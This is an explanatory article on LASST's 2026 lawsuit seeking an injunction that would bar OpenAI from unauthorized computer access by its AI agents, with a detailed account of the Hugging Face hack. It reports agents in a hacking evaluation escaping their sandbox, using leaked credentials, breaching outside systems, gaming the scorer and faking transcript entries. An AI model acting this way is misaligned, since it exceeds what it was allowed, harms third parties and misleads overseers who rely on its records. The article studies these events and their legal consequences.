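# The injunction LASST seeks to bar OpenAI's AI agents from unauthorized computer access

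## The Hugging Face hack and what an injunction is

On September 29, 2026, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in San Francisco Superior Court because OpenAI's AI agents had hacked another company, Hugging Face, in July. LASST wants a court order barring OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorization, directly or through its agents. It asks for no damages, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

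Researchers and companies use Hugging Face's platform to share AI models and the datasets for training and testing them. Much of the material is public, but users can keep datasets private or make others ask for access. The blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, which follows copyright suits against AI companies, reports that Nvidia has bought Hugging Face for $19.93 billion. LASST works through the US courts and public advocacy. Its fundraising page, *Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST)*, lists catastrophic risks from advanced AI and biotechnology as the group's main focus.

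An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks on computers by itself, whereas an ordinary chatbot only answers questions. A developer can run one model as thousands of agents at once, each with its own task and tools. The hack began in a test environment, a set of computers where developers run a model's agents to find out what the model can do. These computers should have no connection to outside systems.

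### Injunctions and contempt

An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. It controls what the defendant does from then on, whereas damages compensate the plaintiff for past harm. An injunction therefore suits a plaintiff whose main worry is that the harm will happen again.

How long an injunction lasts depends on when in the case a judge issues it. In an emergency, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order almost immediately, sometimes before hearing the other side, but it normally lasts only the days or weeks until a proper hearing. A preliminary injunction follows such a hearing and lasts until the court decides the case. Because the plaintiff hasn't proved its case yet, a California judge weighs how likely the plaintiff is to win at trial and how much harm each side would suffer in the meantime. A permanent injunction comes with the final judgment and usually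 has no end date, though the court can modify or dissolve it if the facts or the law change. Some states use different terms, and a "temporary injunction" in Florida is roughly what California calls a preliminary injunction.

A defendant that wilfully disobeys an injunction can be punished for contempt of court. To prove contempt in California, the other side has to show that the order was valid and that the defendant knew about it, was able to obey it and wilfully did not. The penalties in the state's general contempt statute are small for a company of OpenAI's size: a fine of up to $1,000 for each act, up to five days in jail for an individual, and the other side's legal costs for the contempt case. A judge can also jail a person who refuses to do something the order requires, until they do it. For a large company, the publicity and the judge's continuing attention probably matter more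 than the fine.

### What OpenAI was testing

Most of the public facts about the hack come from two reports dated August 26, 2026. One is a technical report by OpenAI with a minute-by-minute timeline. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is an outside study by two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices working from about 1,300 agent transcripts and a copy of the agents' messages to one another. They took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. But OpenAI chose the dates they could examine, June 26 to July 13, and had the right to redact non-public information. They also did not check the claims in OpenAI's report. Hugging Face had already published its account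 on July 16, before anyone knew whose agents they were.

The agents were working on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. Each agent gets a target program with a known flaw and must use it to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag", as proof that it broke in. OpenAI runs such tests to learn how dangerous a model could be and which safeguards it needs before release.

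OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it switched off the classifiers that stop models in its public products from pursuing high-risk hacking. The agents also ran without those products' instructions and automatic review. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the setup of Codex, its coding product, could reduce the tendency to attack systems outside the task to less than one percent of its earlier level.

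Two models took part in the attack. One was an internal research model, never meant for release, that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The other was GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use in a version with safeguards on. Wijk and colleagues attribute about 95% of the agents to the research model and about 5% to Sol.

Some of the ExploitGym tasks had no solution. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents later discussed with each other came from that group. An agent with an impossible task, a large budget and training that rewarded persistence had a strong reason to look for another way to pass.

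### From May to the restart on July 7

Agents often need to install software, so OpenAI deliberately left one opening in the test environment. Agents could fetch software from an internal server running Artifactory, a JFrog product, without contacting the internet directly. On May 12, during a training run, an agent that lacked a file left a note on this server asking other agents for it. Others found such notes and added their own, and the server became what both reports call a message board.

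On May 26, agents first exploited a flaw in the Artifactory server to reach the internet. OpenAI says an internal team noticed message board activity and some disallowed internet access around the same time. During this period, agents in some research runs that permitted limited browsing also found Hugging Face user credentials that people had exposed online. The agents used these credentials to look for files and create content on the platform. OpenAI has found no evidence linking this to the July intrusion.

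On June 26, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of the Artifactory server. A security alert went off the next day. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation whose agents were using the server as a message board and as a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped.

It went on for another week. Late on July 4, the agents' traffic overloaded the server and took it down. On July 5, responders investigating the outage found the administrator-level compromise, took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI paused some evaluations while it investigated. By July 6, it was running a rebuilt server with the known flaw blocked, and it reported the flaw to JFrog. OpenAI then believed it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026).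 It resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7.

OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not realize at the time that the message board existed or why it mattered. That is hard to reconcile with the June 27 alert, when responders had identified the message board, unless the finding never reached those leaders. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. How much this proves about the company's knowledge in the legal sense is contested.

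### The intrusion, July 8 to 13

Just after midnight on July 8 (all times are UTC), agents were back on the public internet through the rebuilt server. By that evening they had a new message board. Wijk and colleagues count roughly 1,200 agents that had used it by July 13, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents in these runs, so the great majority never joined.

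On July 9, agents broke into a customer's application hosted by Modal Labs, a cloud computing company. The application gave them a more convenient way to reach the internet, and they later used it to stage their attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI quotes Modal as confirming that the intrusion did not compromise Modal's platform.

The attack on Hugging Face started on July 10, when an agent found 14 working user credentials in a public dataset and shared them on the message board. Other agents spent the day requesting access to private datasets, with mixed success. Early on July 11, the agent that had found the credentials uploaded a dataset designed to make Hugging Face's servers disclose confidential information. The information they disclosed included credentials for the company's production systems, which run its live service. Hundreds of agents then dropped their other projects. Of the 533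 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours, more than 90% quickly joined the attack. In all, about 700 agents took part.

At 16:07 that day, an agent first ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server. OpenAI reports that from there, the agents gained administrative access across several of Hugging Face's server clusters in under 13 hours.

At about 01:30 on July 12, many of the agents stopped at once, including all those that Wijk and colleagues identified as the main coordinators. The investigators do not know why. They think an outside process probably killed the runs, and they found no sign that the agents had all run out of budget at the same time. The remaining agents continued until Hugging Face cut off their access on July 13.

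LASST's complaint dates the hack to July 10 and 11, while OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems to July 11 through 13. These dates are consistent because the complaint starts from the first use of the leaked credentials.

By OpenAI's account, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained full control of at least one underlying machine. They collected credentials for the company's cloud accounts, private network, code repositories and internal messaging service. They downloaded four private code repositories and some internal data, and they copied material from private datasets, including a 731-megabyte file belonging to a user. They also tried to change code in a private repository, but the change never went into use. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models and datasets,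 and the company verified that its published software was clean. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its own customers' data.

Hugging Face's analysts reconstructed the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events, all of them actions inside the company's own systems. The agents did much more on OpenAI's side, on the message board and elsewhere, that Hugging Face could not see.

### What the agents' recorded reasoning showed

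The agents wrote out their reasoning as they worked, and OpenAI's record of it shows that agents recognized the attack as unethical and outside their assignment, but joined in anyway. Wijk and colleagues give two reasons: the agents expected the attack to help the group's wider effort to cheat on the evaluation, and they were generally inclined to help their "peers". Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) quotes one agent that noted the hack was out of scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another declined to delete or reboot Hugging Face's systems because of "huge ethical risks", but kept using the access it had. Only a handful of the roughly 1,200 agents considered telling a human.

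This overturns a more reassuring account from late July, when Fortune (2026) said that the AI had not known it was hacking and was just completing a task. The article drew on Hugging Face's investigation, and one of the investigators, Adrien Carreira, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. He may well be right about that, but Hugging Face could see only what the agents did on its servers, not their reasoning, which was in OpenAI's records.

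The two August reports differ on what the agents were after. OpenAI says the agents wanted to cheat by finding the solutions to their tasks online. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the answers were the lesser motive. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and inferred that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and fail anyone who had obtained the flag the wrong way, so they did not submit the flags. Instead, they looked for information about the scorer, which they hoped Hugging Face held. OpenAI was not running that check, so the agents could have submitted their flags on the first night and passed. Wijk and colleagues' account of the motive seems stronger because it rests on a close reading of the messages and transcripts from the days of the attack,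 though stealing answers and learning how to get cheating past a scorer are similar aims.

The same worry led agents to tamper with their own records. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent faked actions so that the transcript showed one command while the computer ran another. The cases the investigators found were small tests, and the agents' written reasoning in them was always about fooling the automated scorer, never people.

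The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so they had other AI agents do most of the reading. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that carried out the attack. They report that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about, and warn that their anecdotes may therefore be too charitable to the agents. They also could not rule out that Sol had misled them on purpose.

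### Discovery and disclosure

Hugging Face found the intrusion first, with the help of a monitoring system that uses language models to sort security alerts. On July 16 it announced that an autonomous AI agent system had broken in. It said it did not know which model the system used and had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

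OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face break-in only because they had by then also attacked OpenAI's own systems. An alert on July 19 led responders to an ExploitGym run whose agents were breaking into OpenAI's research infrastructure, and the responders began shutting the evaluation down that day. On July 20 they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the break-in, and its investigation had also turned up the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. OpenAI (2026) publicly disclosed its role on July 21, five days after Hugging Face's announcement and eight days after the agents lost their access. It stopped all use of the research model on July 25.

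OpenAI therefore admits most of the events LASST is suing over. It accepts that its agents left the test environment, used other people's leaked credentials, broke into Hugging Face's production systems and took data and source code. It also accepts that it switched off safeguards for the test, that its staff let the run continue after the June 27 alert, and that it restarted evaluations on July 7. The count of 700 attackers and the findings about the agents' reasoning come from Wijk and colleagues, who worked from records OpenAI supplied.

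OpenAI does not admit legal fault, and in its report it calls the agents' actions unintended. LASST alleges that the company accessed Hugging Face's computers knowingly and without permission. According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, the group also alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of its agents were "running amok" and failed to rein them in. LASST argues that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri called the hack "a serious incident" and the lawsuit "completely without merit".

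## Why a nonprofit sued, July to September 2026

LASST is an unusual plaintiff because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's computers, and LASST's only claimed injury is the staff time it spent on the aftermath. California's anti-hacking law, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA), lets the owner or lessee of a computer or of data sue the hacker for compensation and an injunction if the hack caused some damage or loss. Hugging Face clearly qualifies. The Modal Labs customer whose application the agents broke into might also qualify, as might users whose private data the agents copied. LASST does not, so it sued under the Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which lets private plaintiffs seek injunctions against unlawful or unfair business practices.

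According to Bot Mutiny, LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told WIRED that the group sued because Hugging Face, "the obvious potential plaintiff", was not taking action.

### What Hugging Face did instead

Hugging Face's report to law enforcement left the next step to prosecutors, who would have difficulty proving a crime. The main federal anti-hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires intent, and Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker* points out that no human at OpenAI intended to hack Hugging Face. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risks, thinks a human attacker would have faced much harsher consequences. If a foreign state had done the same, he wrote in answer to questions for KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, "we would likely call this a dangerous act of cyber-espionage",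 and it would eventually lead to an indictment or sanctions.

According to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI in July for $100 million worth of computing power and every execution trace from the agents, meaning the step-by-step records of what they did. OpenAI had agreed to neither request when the article appeared.

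Both demands fit Delangue's public view of the hack. *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face* (Ordonez and Zahn, 2026) quotes a July statement in which he said that "AI safety won't be solved by any single company working in secret" and called for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere". On that view, the traces would show other companies what such an attack looks like and the computing power would help them prepare for one, while winning damages from OpenAI would do neither.

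A lawsuit would still have given Delangue more leverage over the traces, because each side in a civil case can demand relevant evidence from the other and a judge can enforce the demand. Without one, he had no way to insist. A lawsuit would have helped less with the $100 million, because CDAFA compensates a victim for its actual losses, including the cost of checking whether a hacker altered its systems, and Hugging Face's losses probably come to much less.

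Whitmer thinks Hugging Face had reasons other than principle for not acting. "There are structural reasons why we think Hugging Face... is not doing anything," he told WIRED. His quoted remarks don't identify those reasons, but two business ties are plausible candidates. OpenAI is a Hugging Face customer, and on September 3, Nvidia, which supplies chips to AI developers and works with OpenAI, announced that it would buy Hugging Face. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) puts the price at $12.93 billion. ChatGPT Is Eating the World gives $19.93 billion, which differs by one digit and is probably a typo. The pending sale might well have made Hugging Face reluctant to fight one of Nvidia's partners in court. But Delangue had chosen to make requests rather than sue over a month before the announcement, so the sale can't be the whole explanation unless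 talks were already under way.

Hugging Face is not a party to LASST's suit and did not immediately respond when ABC News asked about it. The company could still sue, since CDAFA gives victims three years to do so.

### What officials could compel

By the time LASST filed, Congress and several states had responded to the hack. Most of the responses were letters, which OpenAI did not have to answer.

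On July 31, the consumer group Public Citizen, about 40 other organizations and ten individuals, most of them academics, asked Congress to investigate. Their letter, Public Citizen's *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026), blames the hack on OpenAI's decisions, because the company designed the test environment, set the agents' objectives and controlled the safeguards. LASST did not sign the letter but makes much the same argument in its complaint. The signatories also wanted Congress to consider binding standards for testing advanced AI, because voluntary industry alliances cannot force companies to join or hold them accountable for failures.

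In September, members of a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to ask about the breach, according to Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach*. Defying a subpoena from a congressional committee can lead to prosecution for contempt of Congress, but ignoring a letter from individual members carries no such penalty.

Fifteen state attorneys general had sent their own letter on August 3. It also compelled nothing by itself, but it was harder to ignore because attorneys general can open investigations and can sue under their states' consumer protection laws without showing that they were injured. LASST does have to show its own injury, which is among the weakest points in its case. California used this power to sue OpenAI over the hack in November, as *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc,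 2026) reported, but LASST couldn't count on that in September.

Alabama went furthest before LASST sued. On August 24, its attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the hack. PULSE's *Attacked by A.I. Agents, This Start-Up Embarked on a Crusade* (2026) lists coverage of the subpoena by Reuters, Gizmodo and The Verge. An attorney general's subpoena is a formal demand for documents or testimony. The recipient can challenge it, but refusing to comply after a judge upholds it can be contempt of court. Alabama could therefore use the subpoena to obtain unpublished internal records, but not to make OpenAI change how it tests agents. State investigators also have no general duty to share what they collect with the public or with a private plaintiff such as LASST.

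None of these measures restricted what OpenAI could do next. To get a binding restriction, somebody had to persuade a court or legislature to impose one.

### The gap in California's reporting law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires the largest developers of advanced models to notify the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering a "critical safety incident". KQED concluded in July that OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face hack. According to KQED, the duty covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

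The text of the law is somewhat broader than that. One of the four kinds of critical safety incident it defines requires no injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This category has an exclusion for evaluations, but only for those designed to bring out such deception, and ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking. Investigators disclosed only in August, after KQED's article, that OpenAI's agents had also faked parts of their own transcripts.

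So California could argue that OpenAI should have reported at least some of what happened, but it would be difficult. As far as the investigators could tell, the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, not people. The state would also have to link the deception to a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. KQED's conclusion is probably still right, though it is less certain than it seemed in July.

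The gap had little effect on what the public learned about the Hugging Face hack, because OpenAI announced its role a day after discovering it, and a notice to the state would not have been public anyway. The gap could matter more for incidents that outsiders didn't learn about for months, since even the state had no right to be told about them.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still considers the law strong but that the work isn't finished. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed Wiener's earlier, stricter bill, SB 1047, and signed SB 53 only after Wiener softened it in response to industry opposition.

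### The other incidents

LASST needs to convince a judge that OpenAI's agents are likely to break into other people's computers again. Its complaint therefore lists incidents that became public after July, including an attack on RubyGems in May and others on Australian government websites (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

RubyGems is the public registry from which programmers download software packages written in the programming language Ruby. The attack there involved API keys, which are secret codes that a program uses to prove it has permission to use a service. Registries like RubyGems are sensitive targets because many programs install code from them automatically, so anyone who could alter a popular package could reach every program that installs it.

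In June, an OpenAI agent got into a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Bot Mutiny reports that the Australian authorities found out from an email. OpenAI has apologized to Australia.

OpenAI had disclosed another escape on July 20, the day before it admitted its role in the Hugging Face hack. According to KQED, a different pre-release model got out of its test environment and posted on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and OpenAI paused the model. This was much less serious than the hack, but it shows that OpenAI had also failed to contain a model outside the ExploitGym runs.

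On September 26, three days before LASST sued, Axios reported that leading AI companies were looking into tens of thousands of security incidents. Lotz describes these as possible examples of problematic behavior by agents. The number is weaker evidence against OpenAI than its size suggests, because it covers more than one company, including Anthropic, and many of the incidents may turn out to be minor or not to involve outside computers.

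The RubyGems and Medicare incidents happened in May and June, which helps LASST show that the Hugging Face hack was part of a pattern. But because they came before the changes OpenAI made in response to that hack, they can't show that those changes failed. LASST would need an incident from August or later to show that.

Ordonez and Zahn report that Altman slowed OpenAI's AI development in September, and that in the week of the lawsuit the company paused the release of its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over security concerns. OpenAI can argue that these voluntary steps make a court order unnecessary. LASST can answer that OpenAI could end a voluntary pause at any time but would need a court to lift an injunction.

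### LASST and its lawyers

Whitmer founded LASST in 2024 after more than 15 years as a commercial litigator, according to AIWI's *LASST*, a guide for people thinking of reporting safety problems at AI companies. The group is a tax-exempt charity based in New York. Its senior counsel, Ben Rashkovich, was previously a staff attorney in the technology enforcement division of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency, according to Tech Policy Press' *Ben Rashkovich*.

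Much of LASST's earlier work was public campaigning and amicus briefs, which are arguments an outsider submits in someone else's case. On its fundraising page, LASST says it brought together virologists, epidemiologists and public health professionals to file such briefs in litigation over the origins of COVID-19, seeking outcomes that would deter reckless research on dangerous pathogens. The group also follows court decisions that might help it bring its own cases. One is *Mobley v. Workday*, a discrimination suit over automated hiring software. LASST regards the case as a precedent on who is liable for what AI agents do.

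LASST also helped organize Not For Private Gain, a coalition that urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop OpenAI's corporate restructuring from weakening its charitable mission. It helped write a brief on the restructuring that Encode, an AI safety group, filed in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. LASST says its work helped persuade OpenAI to drop its original plan and keep the nonprofit in control, though many others were pressing for the same thing. The lawsuit over the hack names both that nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, and the company it controls, OpenAI Group PBC.

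NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reports that OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven of its nonprofit critics in 2025 as part of its fight with Musk. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came* lists LASST among them. In many of the subpoenas, OpenAI asked whether Musk funded the groups or was involved with them. The nonprofits called the demands overly broad and a form of intimidation, while an OpenAI executive said there was "a lot more to the story".

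Little is public about who pays for LASST's work. One fundraiser on its page, which also benefits the AI watchdog group the Midas Project, had raised $490 from five people, so most of LASST's money must come from elsewhere. LASST spends some of its funds through a legal defense fund that covers lawyers' fees and court costs for AI whistleblowers who report safety problems.

LASST is representing itself in the OpenAI case together with the law firm Gerstein Harrow. The firm has already argued that people should be held responsible for organizations run largely by software. In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO*, it represented users of a cryptocurrency lending service who had lost money to a hacker. The service had no conventional company behind it, so the users sued the holders of digital tokens that gave them votes on how the service was run. In 2023, a federal court in San Diego allowed a negligence claim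 against some of those holders to proceed.

Whitmer's aims for the new case go beyond Hugging Face. He told Lotz that when AI agents cause harm, he wants "legal mechanisms that tie these harms back to a responsible human" or company. He also hopes an injunction would give OpenAI and the rest of the industry a reason to change how they develop models.

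## The court order requested on September 29, 2026

LASST asks the court to forbid OpenAI three kinds of conduct. Bot Mutiny and Lotz, whose press reports quote the complaint, give the wording. OpenAI would have to refrain from:

- "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" any computer "without authorization", itself or through AI agents
- "engaging in unlawful or unfair business practices"
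- "knowingly employing an unfair business practice that threatens serious harm on the public"

LASST also wants OpenAI to pay its attorneys' fees, and it adds the customary request for "[a]ny other relief deemed just and proper".

### Who the order would bind

LASST sued both OpenAI Group PBC, which develops and sells the models, and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company and appoints its board. OpenAI Group is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' profits. An order against both organizations would keep the foundation from directing conduct that the company could not engage in.

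Sam Altman is not a defendant in this case, though he is in Florida's separate suit against OpenAI. An injunction against a company normally also binds officers and employees who know about it, so an executive who deliberately violated this one could personally face contempt.

Injunctions also commonly extend to a company's "agents", which in law means people or firms that act on its behalf. LASST's wording treats AI agents as a means by which OpenAI acts, so LASST doesn't have to argue that software fits that definition. Any punishment would fall on OpenAI or its staff.

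### Unauthorized access to computers

The ban on unauthorized access is the most specific of the three. It covers "any computers, computer networks, or computer systems" and applies whether the defendants act "themselves or through artificial intelligence agents that they develop, deploy, modify, or use". The wording closely follows the part of CDAFA, California's anti-hacking law, that LASST accuses OpenAI of violating.

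The word "any" means the ban would protect not only Hugging Face but also RubyGems, the Australian Medicare portal and any other computer an agent might reach. The ban is not limited to tests, so it would also apply to agents working for OpenAI's customers.

The phrase "without authorization" narrows the ban further. OpenAI doesn't need permission to enter its own computers, so the ban probably wouldn't cover the agents' takeover of its Artifactory server in June or their attack on its research infrastructure in July. An agent that escaped its test environment would breach the order only if it reached someone else's computer.

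Some harmful conduct involves no unauthorized access. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which four other nonprofits filed against five AI developers in November, describes an AI agent's false report to the Philadelphia police. If the police accept tips from anyone, sending a false one probably isn't unauthorized access. The complaint also mentions an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library. A failed attempt might still count as access if a judge read the order's "accessing" to match CDAFA's definition, which includes communicating with a computer's processing or memory resources.

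The word "knowingly" could exempt much of what happened in July from the order. OpenAI's staff didn't connect the agents to the Hugging Face break-in until July 20. If the order had been in force then, OpenAI could have argued that no human there knew of the access until it was over.

According to Lotz, LASST tries to establish knowledge by alleging in its complaint that the agents themselves "knowingly" accessed Hugging Face without permission, and that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". The allegation about the agents would help LASST only if a judge treated what they wrote in their reasoning as OpenAI's own knowledge. The law normally attributes knowledge to a company through its people, and courts have not settled whether it can also do so through software.

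The more familiar argument is willful blindness, which means strongly suspecting a fact and deliberately avoiding confirmation of it. In a July advisory, the law firm Alston & Bird (2026) wrote that willful blindness can satisfy a knowledge requirement under the federal anti-hacking statute. Carelessness isn't enough. The June 27 alert supports this argument for LASST, but OpenAI can reply that it believed it had fixed the problem before it resumed testing.

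The wording also leaves open what OpenAI must know. A judge could require only that OpenAI knew its agent was using a particular computer, or also that it knew the owner had not allowed this. The difference would matter if an agent logged in with a customer's password and OpenAI wrongly assumed the website permitted it.

The word "causing" lets the order cover OpenAI even when no employee types a command. An August decision by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, makes the order's reach less clear. In Smith's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026), the court lifted a preliminary injunction that had barred the AI company Perplexity from using its browser's AI agent on Amazon's website. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that Perplexity sent instructions to the user's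 computer, which then communicated with Amazon. The court concluded that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's systems, and that Amazon's CDAFA claim was therefore unlikely to succeed.

The July hack looks different because OpenAI launched the agents for its own test, so there was no outside user a court could hold responsible for the access. That is closer to the earlier *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, which the Ninth Circuit distinguished from Amazon's case because Power's own systems had caused messages to go out directly on Facebook's platform. For OpenAI's public products, the answer might depend on where an agent runs. An agent on a customer's laptop resembles Perplexity's, while one that runs on OpenAI's servers at a customer's request doesn't closely match either case.

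The verbs "develop, deploy, modify, or use" nearly match those in AB 316, the California law that bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. LASST added "deploy". "Develop" is the broadest of the four because it could cover an agent that OpenAI built but somebody else runs. A stranger could also build a hacking agent from one of the models that OpenAI has released for anyone to download. Even if a judge decided that OpenAI had "developed" that agent, the order usually wouldn't apply, because OpenAI usually wouldn't know about the break-in.

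According to Bot Mutiny, LASST also accuses OpenAI of taking or using Hugging Face's data and of introducing a "computer contaminant", CDAFA's term for malicious code. The access ban mentions neither. In most hacks this omission makes no difference, because the intruder must first gain unauthorized access, which the ban covers. But an agent with permission to enter a system could copy files it had no permission to take, and LASST would then have to rely on one of the broader prohibitions it requested.

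### Unlawful or unfair business practices

The second prohibition repeats the language of the UCL, the consumer protection law under which LASST sued. The UCL counts a violation of almost any other law as an "unlawful" practice, so read literally, the ban would cover OpenAI's advertising, privacy practices and treatment of employees as well as its agents. The ban also omits the word "knowingly". Lotz quotes only the phrase, and LASST may have tied it to AI agents elsewhere in the sentence. If not, OpenAI could object that the order is too vague to obey.

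"Unfair" probably matters more than "unlawful" for how OpenAI develops agents, because a practice can be unfair without breaking any other law. Lotz quotes LASST's argument that "OpenAI's insistence on externalizing the harms of its unsafe decision-making" is fundamentally unfair, meaning that OpenAI takes the risks and leaves others to deal with the harm. LASST cites a public letter in which OpenAI and other technology leaders urged organizations to make cyber defense an immediate priority for their leadership. The argument has some force, because Hugging Face had to find and stop the intrusion itself before anyone at OpenAI knew about it. But urging others to improve their defenses is not unfair in itself, and the letter would be reasonable advice even if OpenAI's agents had never left the test environment.

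LASST also criticizes OpenAI for giving the agents tasks they couldn't solve as intended and disabling their cyber guardrails. It cites these decisions mainly to show that OpenAI broke the anti-hacking law. If a judge also found the decisions unfair, the second prohibition could stop OpenAI from repeating them, even if no agent reached anyone else's computer.

The third prohibition covers only unfair practices that OpenAI employs "knowingly" and that threaten serious public harm. The second prohibition already forbids everything the third does, so LASST probably included the third as a fallback in case a judge finds the second too broad. Unlike the access ban, the third would let LASST go back to court over a dangerous test before any agent had broken into anything, because the practice need only "threaten" harm.

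Knowledge might be easier to prove here too. OpenAI's staff chose to switch off the classifiers, so they knew about that even if they didn't know that agents were inside Hugging Face. LASST would still have to show that the choice was unfair and threatened serious harm, and perhaps also that OpenAI knew this.

### What LASST did not ask for

LASST gave up little by not seeking damages. The UCL doesn't let private plaintiffs recover damages, only money or property that the defendant took from them, and LASST's claimed loss is staff time. Only public officials can seek civil penalties under the UCL. California did so when it sued the same two OpenAI organizations in November, in the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (abatement is an order to end a public nuisance).

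The other omissions seem more deliberate. None of the three prohibitions specifies a technical safeguard. OpenAI would not have to keep its classifiers on, cut test environments off from the internet, have a person watch the agents or accept an outside monitor. It could also continue developing and releasing models.

Florida had already asked for more than LASST did. Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* reports that on September 28 the state's attorney general asked a court to block OpenAI and Altman from developing models without third-party guardrails. He also wanted them to stop offering ChatGPT to minors, which is unrelated to the hack.

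LASST's lawyers went further in November. Whitmer and Jason Harrow of Gerstein Harrow are among the lawyers for the four nonprofits in the Irreplaceable Education Fund case, which is also a UCL suit, against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. The plaintiffs want to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Whitmer and Harrow evidently don't think the UCL rules out such a request. The plaintiffs in that case are different and may want more than LASST does, but the narrower September request was probably also tactical, because it is much easier to ask a judge to forbid hacking than to halt an industry's main work.

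The request for "any other relief" gives the judge some discretion to add to the order. The UCL allows a judge to make whatever orders are necessary to prevent an unfair practice, including appointing a receiver, who takes charge of property or a business for the court. LASST would still need to explain why OpenAI's conduct justified such an intrusive step, and OpenAI could object.

The UCL doesn't provide for attorneys' fees either. LASST would probably seek them under another California statute, which lets a court award fees to a winning party whose case enforced an important right and significantly benefited the public. In a long case, the fees could cost OpenAI far more than a fine for contempt.

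### Preliminary or permanent

Bot Mutiny reports that LASST wants "injunctions", but neither Bot Mutiny nor Lotz specifies whether it wants a preliminary injunction or only a permanent one. That depends mostly on what LASST files after the complaint, because a plaintiff in California normally has to request a preliminary injunction in a separate motion supported by evidence. Neither report mentions such a motion. Florida, by contrast, requested a temporary injunction on September 28 in a suit it had brought in June.

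Without a preliminary injunction, OpenAI would be under no court order in LASST's case until the final judgment, which could take years. By then, the models and test environments involved in the July hack would be long out of date. The requested order could still apply to their replacements because its general wording isn't tied to any particular model or test.

### How far the wording serves Whitmer's aim

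Whitmer told Lotz that LASST wants to block development practices that let AI agents autonomously cause outside harm. He said an injunction would "incentivize" OpenAI and the industry to change those practices.

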